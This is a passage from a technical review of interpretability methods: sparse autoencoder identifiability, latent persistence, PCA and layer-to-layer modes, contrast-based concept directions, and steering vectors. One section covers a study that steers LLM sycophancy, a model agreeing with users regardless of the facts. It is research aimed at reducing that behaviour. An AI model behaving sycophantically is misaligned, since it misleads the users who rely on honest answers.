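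If prevalence falls as i^(−1.6), the number of features the theorem covers grows with dictionary size m only as m^0.375, so making the dictionary 32 times larger extends the guarantee to less than four times as many features. The constant C weakens the guarantee further. With K = 32, the lowest sparsity level in the experiments, the formula in the proof makes C larger than 10³⁰⁰⁰. Because prevalence cannot exceed 1, the theorem then covers a feature only when almost nothing is missing from the dictionary. A better proof might give a much smaller constant. For now, the support for the recovery principle at realistic sizes comes from simulations by Peng and colleagues, which show far better recovery than the theorem guarantees.

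### Theorem 3: parents and children

The third theorem covers families of one parent and two children, where exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. It guarantees that a large enough dictionary has separate latents that fire with the parent and with each child, but makes no claim about their directions. For a parent i and a child j,

zᵢaᵢ + zⱼaⱼ = (zᵢ + λzⱼ)aᵢ + zⱼ(aⱼ − λaᵢ)

for any λ ≥ 0. Both sides use two directions, and their coefficients are non-zero on the same inputs. If the two features are perpendicular and λ = 1, the child's direction turns by 45 degrees without any change in when either latent fires. In a hierarchy, the theory therefore identifies when the child is present but not the child's direction.

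Peng and colleagues use such families to explain why splitting might be temporary. Suppose "pet" always occurs with either "cat" or "dog", and the three directions are perpendicular.

| Latents available for the family | Best directions, before scaling | Latent that fires for every pet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × pet + cat + dog | Yes |
| 2 | pet + cat; pet + dog | No |
| 3 | pet; cat; dog | Yes |

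They call the mixed directions *molecules*. A general latent should disappear at intermediate dictionary sizes and return at larger ones, which they call *mesoscale* splitting. The last row requires two active latents per input and the middle row only one. If too few latents can be active per input, the general latent may therefore never return, however large the dictionary.

### Matching latents across sizes

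Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, mainly for search. Gemini Embedding 2's vectors have 3,072 dimensions, and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B's have 4,096. They trained TopK autoencoders on about 90 million of these vectors per model, with nine dictionary sizes from 512 to 131,072. The number of active latents, k, was 32 for dictionaries up to size 4,096, 128 for the two largest, and 64 for those in between.

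The method compares a dictionary with a larger one by linking every pair of latents, one from each dictionary, whose signed cosine is at least 0.7, then finding the largest possible one-to-one matching among those links. A latent is *persistent* if it has a partner in every larger dictionary. The reported share is the number of persistent latents divided by the total number of latents in the smaller dictionary, including any that never fire.

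At size 4,096, 72.6 per cent of Gemini latents and 69.4 per cent of Nemotron latents were persistent. When the researchers compared activations instead of directions, requiring a correlation of at least 0.7, the shares were 59.7 and 66.4 per cent. They also trained a second Gemini autoencoder from another seed at three sizes, which helps show how much of the disagreement comes from dictionary size. The table gives the share of latents without a match.

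| Latents | Another seed, Gemini | At least one larger dictionary, Gemini | At least one larger dictionary, Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8.2% | 40.8% | 49.4% |
| 4,096 | 13.0% | 27.4% | 30.6% |
| 32,768 | 45.5% | 51.5% | 61.1% |

Of these three sizes, 4,096 gives the most favourable result. At 32,768, more than half of the latents are missing from at least one of only two larger dictionaries, but almost as many have no match in another run of the same size. Much of the disagreement at 32,768 may therefore come from differences between training runs rather than from the change of size. The number of persistent latents in the Gemini dictionaries still grew from 303 to 2,974 to 15,881, as the recovery principle predicts.

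More prevalent latents were also more likely to persist. At dictionary sizes from 16,384 to 65,536, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more prevalent than a randomly chosen non-persistent one about 80 to 92 per cent of the time. This fits the theory, but prevalent latents also receive more training examples and match more closely between seeds, so one would expect the same pattern even if there were no atomic features.

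A cosine threshold of 0.7 accepts equal mixtures of two features, so the matching rule cannot distinguish pure features from mixtures. In the pet example, pet + cat and the single-latent mixture would both match "pet", with cosines of 0.707 and 0.816. A latent can therefore count as persistent even if it changes from a mixture to a pure feature or remains a mixture throughout.

### Matching latents across training data

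For the second prediction, Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on the full data and on four subsets. Two of the subsets divided the datasets into those built from Wikipedia and the rest, and the other two divided the same datasets at random. Between pairs of dictionaries trained on different data, 41 to 74 per cent of latents had no match. Given the results at 4,096 and 32,768 latents, changing only the seed at this size would probably also leave a substantial share unmatched, so the change in data cannot explain all of the mismatch.

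PCA directions matched far less often, with a median share of 1 per cent and a maximum of 15 per cent, even with either sign allowed. This fits the earlier result that changing the mix of texts can rotate principal directions even if the network stays the same. It also suggests that similar covariance matrices alone do not explain the agreement between dictionaries.

The comparison puts PCA at a disadvantage because the researchers matched all 3,072 or 4,096 principal directions, and most of these probably have eigenvalues too close together to determine the individual directions. Repeating PCA on random halves of one dataset would show how much of the mismatch comes from these close eigenvalues, and principal angles would show whether the leading subspaces agree.

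### Parent latents that disappear and return

The third test used labels with a known hierarchy: the first one or two letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species. For each label, Peng and colleagues chose the latent and firing threshold with the best F1 score on half of the data and evaluated them on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest for dictionaries of size 65,536 or 131,072, so large dictionaries did not detect specific categories at the expense of general ones.

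In the Gemini dictionaries, the general latent for words starting with "a" disappeared and then returned as dictionary size increased, as predicted. With 512 latents, the best latent for these words fired on at least 88 per cent of the words in each of four groups ("ab", "ah", "ap" and "as"). With 2,048 latents, the best latent still fired on all "ah" words but on only 24 to 39 per cent of the words in the other three groups, each of which had its own latent. With 131,072 latents, a general latent again fired on at least 93 per cent of the words in each group.

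However, k was 32 in the first two dictionaries and 128 in the last. When the researchers also used k = 128 in smaller dictionaries, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active latents. This finding supports their warning about sparsity, but it removes the best evidence that general latents disappear and return because of dictionary size alone.

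### Simulations of size and sparsity

Peng and colleagues tested recovery directly by simulating activations in 512 dimensions with exactly eight active features. Some datasets had 4,096 unrelated features, and others had 3,072 features in families of a parent and two children. The researchers trained dictionaries with as few as 128 latents and varied k from 1 to 32.

With k correctly set to 8 and prevalence weights that fell as i^(−1.6), the activations of at least 92 per cent of latents matched in every larger dictionary, at a stricter threshold of 0.8. Directions were less persistent in the hierarchical data, where the share that persisted rose from 61.5 per cent with 128 latents to 91.8 per cent with 2,048. This would be expected if small dictionaries learn molecules. Setting k slightly above or below 8 did little harm, but setting it much too low made activations far less persistent,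 even where the directions still matched.

In the embedding models, only 60 to 66 per cent of latents at size 4,096 had persistent activations, even at the more lenient threshold of 0.7. Latents are thus much less stable on real data than in simulations that satisfy the theory's assumptions. The gap could come from a poorly chosen k, correlated features, harder optimisation, or a postulate that does not hold.

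### Which latents are the basic ones?

Leask and colleagues express latents from a large dictionary as combinations of directions like those in smaller ones. Peng and colleagues do the reverse, taking a latent that fires on several senses of "transform" from their 4,096-latent dictionary and expressing it in terms of latents from their 131,072-latent dictionary. The largest contributions come from latents for the word itself, the Transformers film franchise, change, electrical transformers and geometric transformations.

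Such breakdowns cannot establish which directions are basic. If direction A is the sum of B and C, then B is also A minus C, and C is A minus B. Peng and colleagues have no independent list of true features, so they call the latents of their largest dictionary "proxy" atoms. Overlap between latents gives somewhat better evidence. Among latents for prefixes that start with "a", the median cosine fell from 0.144 at size 32,768 to 0.008 at size 131,072, so the larger dictionary's latents no longer shared an obvious common part. But k also doubled between those two sizes.

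Persistence across dictionary sizes and datasets also does not prove that a direction represents a single concept, because a direction that merges two concepts that always occur together can persist too. The recovery principle excludes this case by assumption, so the tests cannot detect it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not prove that atomic features exist. Agreement across sizes and datasets is evidence against the view that dictionaries are arbitrary, but other theories of stable directions would also predict it.

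Peng and colleagues tested the theory only on embeddings of whole texts, and they suggest testing it on the residual stream next. Curved concepts are another difficulty. The activations of twelve month-related latents reproduce the ring of dates in the year. The researchers consider this consistent with atomic features, but an arbitrary tiling of the ring would also reproduce it.

The GPT-2 dictionaries of Leask and colleagues had only about 40 to 44 latents active at once, even as their size grew from 1,536 to 98,304. Under the atomic theory, such a limit could itself force a large dictionary to learn combinations such as the Einstein latent. Training the dictionary of 49,152 latents with more active at once and repeating the meta-autoencoder analysis would test this and could bring the two positions closer, but neither group reports doing so. If the shared parts largely disappeared, the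 sparsity level would explain the combinations. If the shared parts remained at every plausible sparsity level, the claim that large dictionaries converge on atomic features would be much harder to defend.

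## Principal directions and steering directions in trained networks

Researchers often take directions straight from the activations, without a dictionary, and use them to steer a network or to remove something from it. These are either principal directions or directions that separate two sets of examples. Such a direction can strongly change the network's behaviour, and can be nearly the same when computed from different samples, even if it mixes several concepts.

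### How activations vary

In *Intrinsic Structure*, Dhor and Chen (2026) measured the variance of *attention writes* in Qwen3-8B-Base. These are the vectors that attention adds to the residual stream at one layer. Their *effective rank*, here the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue, was 10.8 in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The leading principal direction therefore accounts for about 9 per cent of the variance, about 380 times as much as an average direction.

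The effective rank does not determine the gaps between eigenvalues. Eleven equal eigenvalues would give an effective rank of 11, but none of the eleven directions would be identifiable. Eigenvalues that fell as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on would give an effective rank of 8.9. The first gap would then be half the largest eigenvalue, the tenth about 1 per cent of it, and the hundredth 0.01 per cent. If the covariance matrix had an error of 1 per cent of the largest eigenvalue, the Davis–Kahan theorem would guarantee that the estimated first direction was within about 2 degrees of the true one, but would guarantee nothing from the seventh direction onwards.

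The spectrum also depends on the layer and the text. In GPT-2 small, activations grow 4.3 times longer across the layers that Dhor and Chen analysed, so PCA on several layers at once would mostly describe the last ones. Ettori (2026), in *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning*, uses a small recurrent network to predict when a language model's output is false, based on the eigenvalue gaps and other spectral statistics of the model's activations as it generates text. This works only if the spectrum changes between passages, so a direction with a clear gap in one collection of texts may lack one elsewhere. Ettori also treats eigenvalues above the range expected from pure noise as carriers of causal information. A large eigenvalue shows that many coordinates vary together, but two correlated concepts can produce one as easily as a single concept can.

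### Where the gaps vanish in a word hierarchy

Nava and Wyart derive the gaps from word statistics. The further apart two words are in WordNet, a database of word meanings, the less often they occur near each other. For the family tree of organisms described earlier, a normalised measure of co-occurrence falls with the number of steps t roughly as

1.967 e^(−1.235t).

In their idealised model, this is also the inner product of the two words' vectors in word2vec, a method that learns one vector per word. The formula gives these eigenvalues for the seven words "organism", "plant", "animal", "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish":

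| Eigenvalue | What the direction separates |
|---|---|
| 3.47 | Nothing; all words have the same sign |
| 2.71 | Animals from plants |
| 1.80 and 1.80 | Birds from fish and flowers from trees, in any mixture |
| 1.73 | The most general word from the most specific ones |
| 1.20 and 1.06 | Finer patterns across the levels of the tree |

Nava and Wyart prove that broad splits have larger eigenvalues than narrow ones, and that splits at the same level have equal eigenvalues if the tree is symmetric. Equal splits can mix, so they test measures that are robust to this mixing. Comparing the subspaces spanned by the first k directions is one way to do this, but the accuracy guarantee depends on k. With an estimation error of 0.05, the plane spanned by the first two directions is accurate to about 6 degrees. Taking three directions would include only one of the two with equal eigenvalues. Taking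 four leaves an eigenvalue gap of only 0.07 below the subspace, which is too small for a guarantee.

Nava and Wyart found the predicted pattern in word2vec and in the *unembeddings* of Gemma 2B, the vectors the model uses to score each possible next word. Both consist of weights, with one vector per word, rather than activations. The quantitative tests also used perfectly balanced trees, which favour equal eigenvalues, and those of an irregular hierarchy would generally be less equal.

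Other researchers have explained hierarchical geometry by its function. If the direction separating birds from fish were perpendicular to the one separating animals from plants, a model could change "bird" to "fish" without affecting "animal". Nava and Wyart show that word co-occurrence alone produces nearly the same geometry. A clear principal direction for animals against plants may therefore reflect how often words appear together in the training text, so it is weak evidence that the model uses "animal" as a separate variable.

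### Modes between layers

PCA describes the variation at one layer and ignores what later layers do with it. Dhor and Chen instead treat the forward pass as a system that evolves from layer to layer. The activation xₗ at layer l is the state, and the attention write uₗ is an outside input. They choose N functions Ψ(x) of the activation, made up of its leading principal coordinates and some random cosine waves, and fit the linear rule

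Ψ(xₗ₊₁) ≈ AΨ(xₗ) + Buₗ.

The eigenvectors of A, called *modes*, are patterns that grow from one layer to the next if their eigenvalue has absolute value above 1 and fade if it is below 1. Expressing the functions in a different basis replaces A with TAT⁻¹ for some invertible matrix T, which leaves the eigenvalues unchanged.

Their main theorem states that the error of the eigenvalues estimated from M samples is at most proportional to

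κ√(N/M).

Here κ is the *condition number* of the modes, which equals 1 if they are perpendicular and grows as they become nearly parallel. The error shrinks as M^(−1/2), so a hundred times more data makes it ten times smaller. A second theorem shows that no method can improve on this rate. The bound for the modes has an extra factor of κ/Δ, where Δ is the smallest distance between two eigenvalues. The bound for the eigenvalues requires no such gap if it includes an extra factor of about 2N.

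This is a more extreme form of the contrast between eigenvalues and principal directions in PCA. Δ was about 0.003 for GPT-2 small. Dhor and Chen estimate that the guarantee requires about 10 million samples for the eigenvalues and about 6 × 10¹⁶ for the modes. At a realistic sample size, the theorem therefore identifies the eigenvalues but not the modes, which are the directions an analyst would name or steer with.

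To test the predicted rate, they fitted A to two separate halves of the data and compared the eigenvalues. The largest disagreement shrank as M^(−0.51) for Qwen3-8B-Base, close to the prediction, but only as M^(−0.33) for Gemma-2-2B and M^(−0.29) for GPT-2 small. At the GPT-2 small rate, using 100 times as much data reduces the disagreement by a factor of 3.7. Even for Qwen, the median disagreement shrank only as M^(−0.34).

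The spectrum depends on the chosen functions as well as the model, although Dhor and Chen call it intrinsic to the model. The theorem assumes that the functions at one layer determine the same functions at the next, apart from the attention input. In the experiments, the linear rule's prediction error was 15 to 30 per cent of the size of the target, and more data does not remove it. Treating the attention writes differently changed the eigenvalues by five to nine times as much as they differed between the two halves of the data. A proposed test for whether two models share a spectrum also failed a control, because it classified two models with the same architecture but different training seeds as distinct.

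### Why modes and principal directions differ

Another of their theorems compares the modes with the principal directions of Ψ when the inputs uₗ are random and unrelated across layers. If every principal direction is also a mode, then the modes must be perpendicular to one another, because principal directions are, and κ must be 1. A system with κ = 1 is called *normal*. In any other system, at least one principal direction is not a mode.

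The measured condition numbers were 78.7 for GPT-2 small, 38.2 for Gemma-2-2B and 494.7 for Qwen3-8B-Base, so the two sets of directions cannot coincide in these fits. The theorem does not determine how far apart they are. In a two-dimensional example with κ near 500, one principal direction is 89.7 degrees from the nearest mode, but the angle may be different in other systems with the same κ.

However, the condition number depends on the coordinates. If the modes are used as axes, A becomes diagonal and κ is 1, although the eigenvalues and the network stay the same. The conflict between the modes and the principal directions therefore depends on the coordinate system. In the convergence experiment, which used 32 functions, the condition numbers for the same three models were 236.5, 130.0 and 53.2, so Qwen ranks last instead of first.

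Dhor and Chen then asked which directions matter more for a known behaviour. Given a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small assigns a higher probability to "Mary" than to "John" as the next word. The table shows how much of this preference disappeared when they removed directions from layer 9.

| Directions removed | 8 | 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Principal directions | 60% | 67% |
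| Modes | 25% | 41% |
| Random directions | at most 7% | at most 7% |

The modes did better than random directions but clearly worse than PCA. The choice of modes was unstable. When the researchers repeated the analysis on separate samples, the subspaces spanned by the 16 most influential modes had a median agreement of only 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. The modes also did not match the attention heads known to produce the behaviour.

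PCA's success does not show that its directions are concepts, because removing the directions of greatest variance changes the activations more than removing most others, and so is likely to disrupt many behaviours at once. When Dhor and Chen used each set of directions to predict the activations at later layers, PCA's advantage was also mostly local, falling from a normalised value of 0.48 one layer ahead to 0.12 nine layers ahead. The modes did not outperform PCA at any distance tested.

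They also attribute the seed dependence of sparse autoencoders to the training objective, which does not require the latents at one layer to determine those at the next. That requirement is a condition of their theorem, but a dictionary can be unique without it, since Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem places no condition on later layers. An experiment on GPT-2 gives the explanation little support. Adding a penalty that encourages the condition reduced the disagreement between eigenvalues by 41 per cent, but it also made the latents less stable across seeds, lowering their average best cosine from 0.526 to 0.428.

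### A first identifiability theorem?

Dhor and Chen say their main result is, to their knowledge, the first identifiability theorem for a "mechanistic-interpretability primitive". Their definition of this term includes sparse autoencoders, but Chen, Sheen and colleagues had already proved a recovery theorem for those in 2025. The theorems of Garfinkle and Hillar on dictionaries and of Comon on independent components are even older, though they are not specific to neural networks.

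Dhor and Chen distinguish their result from independent component analysis because eigenvalues are ambiguous only in order, not in sign or scale. This is true, but it follows from estimating numbers instead of directions. They also acknowledge that system identification methods already recover linear systems up to a change of basis, and a change of basis leaves the eigenvalues unchanged. Their new contribution is narrower than the general claim suggests. They give an error rate, with explicit conditions, for the eigenvalues of a linear description of how a transformer's activations change between layers.

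### Directions found by contrast

To find a direction for a chosen concept, researchers usually compare examples that have the concept with examples that lack it. They may take the difference between the two average activations, train a linear probe to separate the groups, or pair the examples and apply PCA to the set of within-pair differences. These methods agree in simple cases but can give quite different directions when concepts are correlated.

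Suppose that an image model has perpendicular unit directions a₁ for "beard" and a₂ for "necktie". Half the people in a set of photographs have beards. A necktie appears on 60 per cent of those with a beard and 20 per cent of those without. The difference of means is then

a₁ + (0.6 − 0.2)a₂ = a₁ + 0.4a₂,

which is 22 degrees from the beard direction. The calculation is the same as for hedging, with a labelled concept in place of a latent.

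For PCA, we pair each bearded person with a randomly chosen person without a beard. The difference within each pair is always 1 along a₁. Along a₂, the difference is 1, 0 or −1, with mean 0.4 and mean square 0.56. The table compares the methods on this example, assuming noise of variance σ² in every direction.

| Method | Angle from the beard direction |
|---|---|
| Linear probe, σ² = 0.01 | 1° |
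| Linear probe, σ² = 0.2 | 11° |
| Difference of means | 22° |
| PCA of paired differences, mean not subtracted | 31° |
| PCA of all activations, mean subtracted | 44° |
| PCA of paired differences, mean subtracted | 90° |

The result in the last row arises because every pair differs by the same amount along the beard direction. Subtracting the mean difference removes this shared part and leaves the necktie as the main source of variation. "The first principal component of the paired differences" can therefore mean two very different directions, depending on whether the mean difference is subtracted first.

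The probe in this table is a linear discriminant, which divides the difference of means by the average variation within the two groups. The necktie varies a lot within each group, so it gets little weight in the probe as long as the noise is small. If the two concepts were not perpendicular, the probe would turn towards a direction perpendicular to "necktie", and that direction is better for detecting beards than for steering.

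Better pairs can help more than a better algorithm. If each pair showed the same person in the same clothes, with and without a beard, every difference would equal a₁ apart from noise, so the difference of means and PCA without centring would both find the beard direction. But the analyst has to know which other concepts to hold constant, and some concepts, such as "short" and "starts with S", can't be varied separately.

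### What a successful probe can show

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, examined the related mistake of concluding that an image model relies on a concept because a probe can detect it. They generated artificial images from a known causal model and gave each method a set of candidate concepts, most of which did not influence the network. When the correlation between these irrelevant concepts and the relevant ones rose from 0 to 0.6, linear probes assigned 8 to 12 times as much importance to the irrelevant ones.

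Their method, ICON, considers all the labelled concepts together and estimates how much of a layer's variance each one explains. With ICON, the importance of the irrelevant concepts rose by a factor of at most 1.2. In a second test, the researchers trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without microscope borders, so the model could not have learned to rely on them. They then added borders to test images, mainly those of melanoma. As the correlation between the border and melanoma increased, the probe assigned the border up to 12 per cent of the total importance, while ICON assigned it less than 1 per cent.

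When two concepts could equally explain some of the variance, ICON assigns that variance to the concept with the stronger contribution. This reduces false alarms but cannot establish which of two nearly inseparable concepts the network uses. In the artificial images, where the right answer was known, ICON was the most accurate method in the internal layers, but its error was still 0.22 to 0.34, where 1 is complete disagreement. The tests also do not show how ICON performs on language models.

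### PCA as a steering method

Most steering adds a single vector to the activations, but PCA also allows researchers to act on a whole subspace. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, did this for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts. From 200 pairs of prompts in which the answer on offer was either the user's opinion or the model's own unbiased choice, they computed the differences in activation, subtracted the mean difference μ, and kept the first 100 or 150 principal directions. They then changed each activation h to

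μ + β²p + βr,

where p is the part of h − μ inside the subspace and r is the rest. Values of β above 1 tended to make the answers more honest, and values below 1 more sycophantic.

The researchers compared this with adding the difference of means and with three other methods, on three language models and three datasets. They measured the largest change achieved in each direction and the rank correlation between steering strength and the behaviour. A correlation of 1 means that the behaviour always increases with steering strength.

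| Method | Increase in honesty | Decrease in sycophancy | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA subspace | 13.5 | 15.4 | 0.92 |
| Difference of means | 8.2 | 13.2 | −0.12 |
| Few-shot prompting | 11.7 | 13.4 | 0.46 |
| Rotation in a plane | 2.2 | 2.0 | −0.29 |
| Conceptor (soft projection) | 4.0 | 9.6 | −0.23 |

The changes are in percentage points. The PCA method was only about 2 points ahead of the best alternative on each of these two measures. Its main advantage was predictability, since steering with the other methods more often had the opposite of the intended effect. But the comparison covers one behaviour, and the method's developers also ran the alternatives, so it cannot show how PCA compares in general.

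The formula depends only on the subspace, so rotating the principal directions within it or reversing their signs leaves p unchanged. The method can therefore work even if no individual direction is identifiable. This matters because 200 samples are far too few to determine 100 directions reliably in a space of about 4,000 dimensions. The pairs also differ in the content of the answers, so many of the 100 directions may reflect subject matter. Chen and colleagues' argument that sycophancy has several dimensions is plausible, but the number of dimensions can't be inferred from the size of the best-performing subspace.

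The researchers subtracted the mean difference, which is the usual steering vector, before applying PCA, so it does not necessarily lie in the subspace. In the beard example, this subtraction removed the concept altogether. They describe only the method's observed effect on the answers and make no claim about the mechanism.

### Many steering vectors with the same effect

If several vectors steer a model equally well, success in steering cannot show which of them represents the concept. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make this argument formally. For a small steering strength α, adding αv to an activation changes the model's output scores by approximately

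αJv,

where the matrix J contains the derivatives of the scores with respect to the activation. If some non-zero vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then v + v₀ has the same effect as v. Their Proposition 1 concludes that infinitely many vectors in different directions are equivalent to v.

The argument needs such a v₀ to exist. A language model has many more output scores than activation dimensions, so J could have full rank and leave no exact null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that its effective rank is often smaller, which means that moving along some directions barely changes the output scores, though it may still change them. J also changes with the prompt, and its null space can change too. In 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated null spaces of 1,000 dimensions each generally share only the zero vector. The definition of equivalence requires v and v + v₀ to be equivalent on every prompt,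 so the null spaces for different prompts must overlap systematically.

They tested equivalence on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed v as the difference of means over 50 contrasting pairs, then added a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to it. Classifiers scored the text each model produced on 100 test prompts. The researchers measured the change by Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated absolute values below 0.2 as negligible.

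With ten random vectors per trait, the average was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. In a larger test with 50 vectors, seven of the ten combinations of trait and model averaged below 0.2. The other three, sentiment in both models and politeness in Llama, ranged from 0.24 to 0.29. The pattern held approximately across the steering strengths tested, up to α = 3.

The random vectors do not test the proposition directly, because they were chosen to be perpendicular to v, not drawn from the null space of J. Suppose one direction g fully controlled a trait. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 0.016 with g, so adding it to v would barely affect the trait. The experiment would give the same result even though g was unique. The size of the change also matters, and it depends on the length of v, which the formula for v does not fix. Adding a perpendicular unit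 vector turns v by 45 degrees if v has length 1, but by only 6 degrees if v has length 10.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also estimate the size of the null space from the covariance of the activations. This measures the directions in which the activations vary little on ordinary text, but a change along such a direction may still strongly affect the model's output.

Their comparison of two extraction methods is closer to practice. For each trait, they computed a second vector by PCA, and its cosine with the difference of means ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. Even so, Cohen's d between the effects of the two vectors was at most about 0.25 in absolute value. For sentiment in Llama, the cosine was −0.54 and d was 0.19. But the sign of a principal direction is arbitrary, so PCA could equally have returned the opposite vector, with a cosine of +0.54. In a linear model, reversing a vector reverses its effect,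 so both versions can match the effect of the difference of means only if all three vectors have little effect. Similar scores are therefore informative only when each vector clearly changes the trait compared with no steering.

Steering can still work despite this ambiguity. If v and v + v₀ produce the same outputs, both are equally useful for controlling them. Adding v may change a trait such as formality or honesty, but this does not show that v is the model's own direction for that trait.

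The proposition's definition of equivalence compares only outputs, although it supposedly covers researchers who can also observe a layer's activations. With enough data, those activations determine the difference of means uniquely, even when its effect on outputs does not. A defender of steering vectors can raise this objection, but uniqueness does not establish what the vector means. The difference of means for "beard" was also unique and still contained part of "necktie".

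A stronger test of the proposition would be to find directions that barely affect the output on a large and varied set of prompts, scale them to the length of v, add them to v, and check the outputs on new prompts. If the outputs were the same as with v alone, and v alone clearly changed them from the unsteered outputs, then behaviour would not determine the steering direction.
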